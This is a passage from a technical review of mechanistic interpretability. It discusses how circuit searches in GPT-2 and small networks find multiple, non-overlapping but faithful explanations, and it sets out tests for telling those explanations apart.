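Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of those, removing the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the table, while removing the MLP layers did the opposite. The researchers then ran the same circuit search on these six. Circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their connections and worked equally well on each other's data, whereas circuits for different rules shared 21%, and the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. So the method can detect separate mechanisms when they are as distinct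 as these, though mechanisms in a language model may overlap much more.

Another language task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject, gave similar results. Circuits transferred well between bands, and they did significantly better on their own band in only one of the five models. The asymmetry between rare and common words reversed in four models, which suggests the asymmetry was specific to the copying task.

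The copying result remains somewhat uncertain. The small advantage on a circuit's own condition was statistically significant in all five models. It disappeared under zero ablation, which Bayat Makou and colleagues take as a sign that resampling had caused it. But zero ablation also reduced the three largest models to near-zero accuracy, so there was little advantage left to measure. The search kept or removed each connection at all positions together, so it could not detect bands that use the same connection at different positions, or different features inside the same component. The study covers one model family and one kind of variation in the input.

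### Incompatible explanations that all pass

A small network shows how two contradictory explanations can both be perfectly faithful. Suppose it has to answer yes if exactly one of *a* and *b* is 1, and it has four hidden units:

| *a*, *b* | $h_1$: *a* only | $h_2$: *b* only | $h_3$: at least one | $h_4$: both | $h_1 + h_2 + h_3 - h_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
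| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The network answers yes if the last column is positive. With $h_3$ and $h_4$ set to zero, the other two units still get every case right, and $h_3$ and $h_4$ do too when the other two are set to zero. One researcher could report that the network recognizes the two acceptable cases separately, and another that it subtracts "both" from "at least one". Each would have a perfect circuit, and the two circuits would share no units.

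Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied this in small networks trained on yes-or-no functions like this one. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Méloux's team enumerated every candidate explanation and found many that met the usual criteria. A network could have several circuits that made no errors, a circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could pass the tests of causal abstraction. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network.

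In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in language models. They searched for sets of connections that could do a task with everything else set to zero. After finding one set, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its connections.

On the two-name task, this gave two circuits in GPT-2 with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Both chose the correct name every time, but they shared only 96 connections, roughly twice the 46 or so expected from random sets of those sizes. Circuits from 20 such searches averaged 99.6% accuracy, but only 11 connections appeared in every circuit. Other tasks gave similar results, including docstrings, where two accurate circuits overlapped by 11%.

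Chen and colleagues' results don't establish their conclusion that many mechanisms for the task are active at once during normal operation. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections, but accuracy falls to 46%, about chance. The second circuit evidently works in isolation but not alongside the rest of the network when the first is missing. Silencing everything else may have made it effective, much as the patch along the mixed direction made $h_2$ effective. Running the same search on a network with random weights would help show how much the search itself can create.

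They also prove that if the contributions of connections roughly add up, nearly equivalent circuits with little overlap should exist. Their graph of GPT-2 has about 32,500 connections, and so many possible subsets of them that some very different ones must have nearly the same total effect on the output. This argument is about which subsets can reproduce an answer, not which ones produce it in a normal run.

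### A circuit with three connections

The most extreme circuit Chen and colleagues found has only three connections. The input feeds the first MLP layer, which feeds the value of head 10.7, which feeds the output. With everything else set to zero, the circuit chooses the correct name 86.7% of the time.

Given what its components can access, this circuit could be choosing the right name simply by averaging over the text, though this explanation still needs testing. Nothing in the circuit feeds the query or keys of head 10.7, so they are the same at every position and the head must spread its attention evenly. It cannot look for "Mary" or respond to a signal to avoid "John". But the head is a Negative Name Mover, which lowers the logits of names it attends to. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so even attention would lower the logit of "John" about twice as much.

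In the normal model, head 10.7 does have information in its query and keys, and the Name Mover Heads attend selectively. The three-connection circuit therefore produces the answer in a way that may have little to do with how GPT-2 usually does. Cutting any one of the circuit's connections in the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while cutting any two reduced it to about 31%. One cut already breaks the chain from input to output, so the further drop in accuracy after a second cut must involve other routes through the same components.

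Chen and colleagues also argue that these connections are not essential. When they excluded all three, their search found no circuit above 80% accuracy on the full task, but it found good circuits after they separated sentences by which name came first. However, the correct name is always in the same place within each of those subsets, so a circuit could pick the first name every time, or the second, without any information about which one repeats. Success on these easier tasks doesn't show that the three connections are unnecessary for the full task.

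### What follows if several explanations pass

Some researchers conclude that the mechanism is not identifiable, meaning that the tests cannot single out one explanation even with unlimited data. The enumeration in small networks supports this for the criteria it used, and Chen and colleagues call circuit explanations "inherently non-canonical". They give strong evidence that current searches have no unique answer, but weaker evidence that the model has many working mechanisms.

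A second response is to use stricter tests, which do remove candidates. In the four-unit network, Wang and colleagues' completeness test would reject both circuits. If $h_1$ is set to zero, the first circuit fails on *a* = 1, *b* = 0, but the full network still answers correctly because of $h_3$. In GPT-2, one search method found circuits for the two-name task that overlapped by as little as 6% when it only had to preserve the choice between names. When it had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word, the lowest overlap rose to 34%. On docstrings, it rose from 11% to 34%.

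Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend scoring individual connections and testing each circuit on the other conditions. They also recommend running at least three searches and keeping the connections that most of them find. These steps make a circuit more reproducible, but they may also discard a real but redundant route that only some searches find, so agreement between searches does not prove that a circuit is complete.

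Others accept that there may be more than one correct explanation. Wu and colleagues expect large models to have several valid high-level descriptions, particularly when the descriptions are simple, and Chen and colleagues still regard the circuits they find as meaningful. This is reasonable if the explanations describe the same computation at different levels of detail, or if a researcher only needs one reliable way to change a behaviour. It is less satisfactory if the explanations predict different results for the same experiment. In the four-unit network, the two explanations give opposite predictions about whether removing $h_1$ will cause an error, so at least one of them is wrong. Barez and colleagues report calls for interpretability claims to be falsifiable, and researchers can test such claims by checking conflicting predictions like these.

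Checking access can still eliminate candidates when their scores are equal:

- **Check the circuit's own connections.** If nothing feeds a head's query or keys, an explanation in which the head selects a particular name is wrong for that circuit.
- **Exchange the whole vector.** If a fact differs between two inputs but exchanging a component's entire activation has no effect, a patch along one direction is poor evidence that the component passes the fact on. Backup components or cancelling signals could still hide its role.
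- **Vary the fact separately from its shortcuts.** Mixing both orders of names excludes any circuit that always chooses the first one.
- **Test sources together.** Wu and colleagues found no usable direction for name order in any single head of GPT-2's layer 8, but did find one in the combined output of its heads.

None of these checks can distinguish the two explanations of the four-unit network, because all four units have access to both inputs. Only interventions for which the explanations predict different results can distinguish them, and here those interventions would show that the network uses both methods at once.
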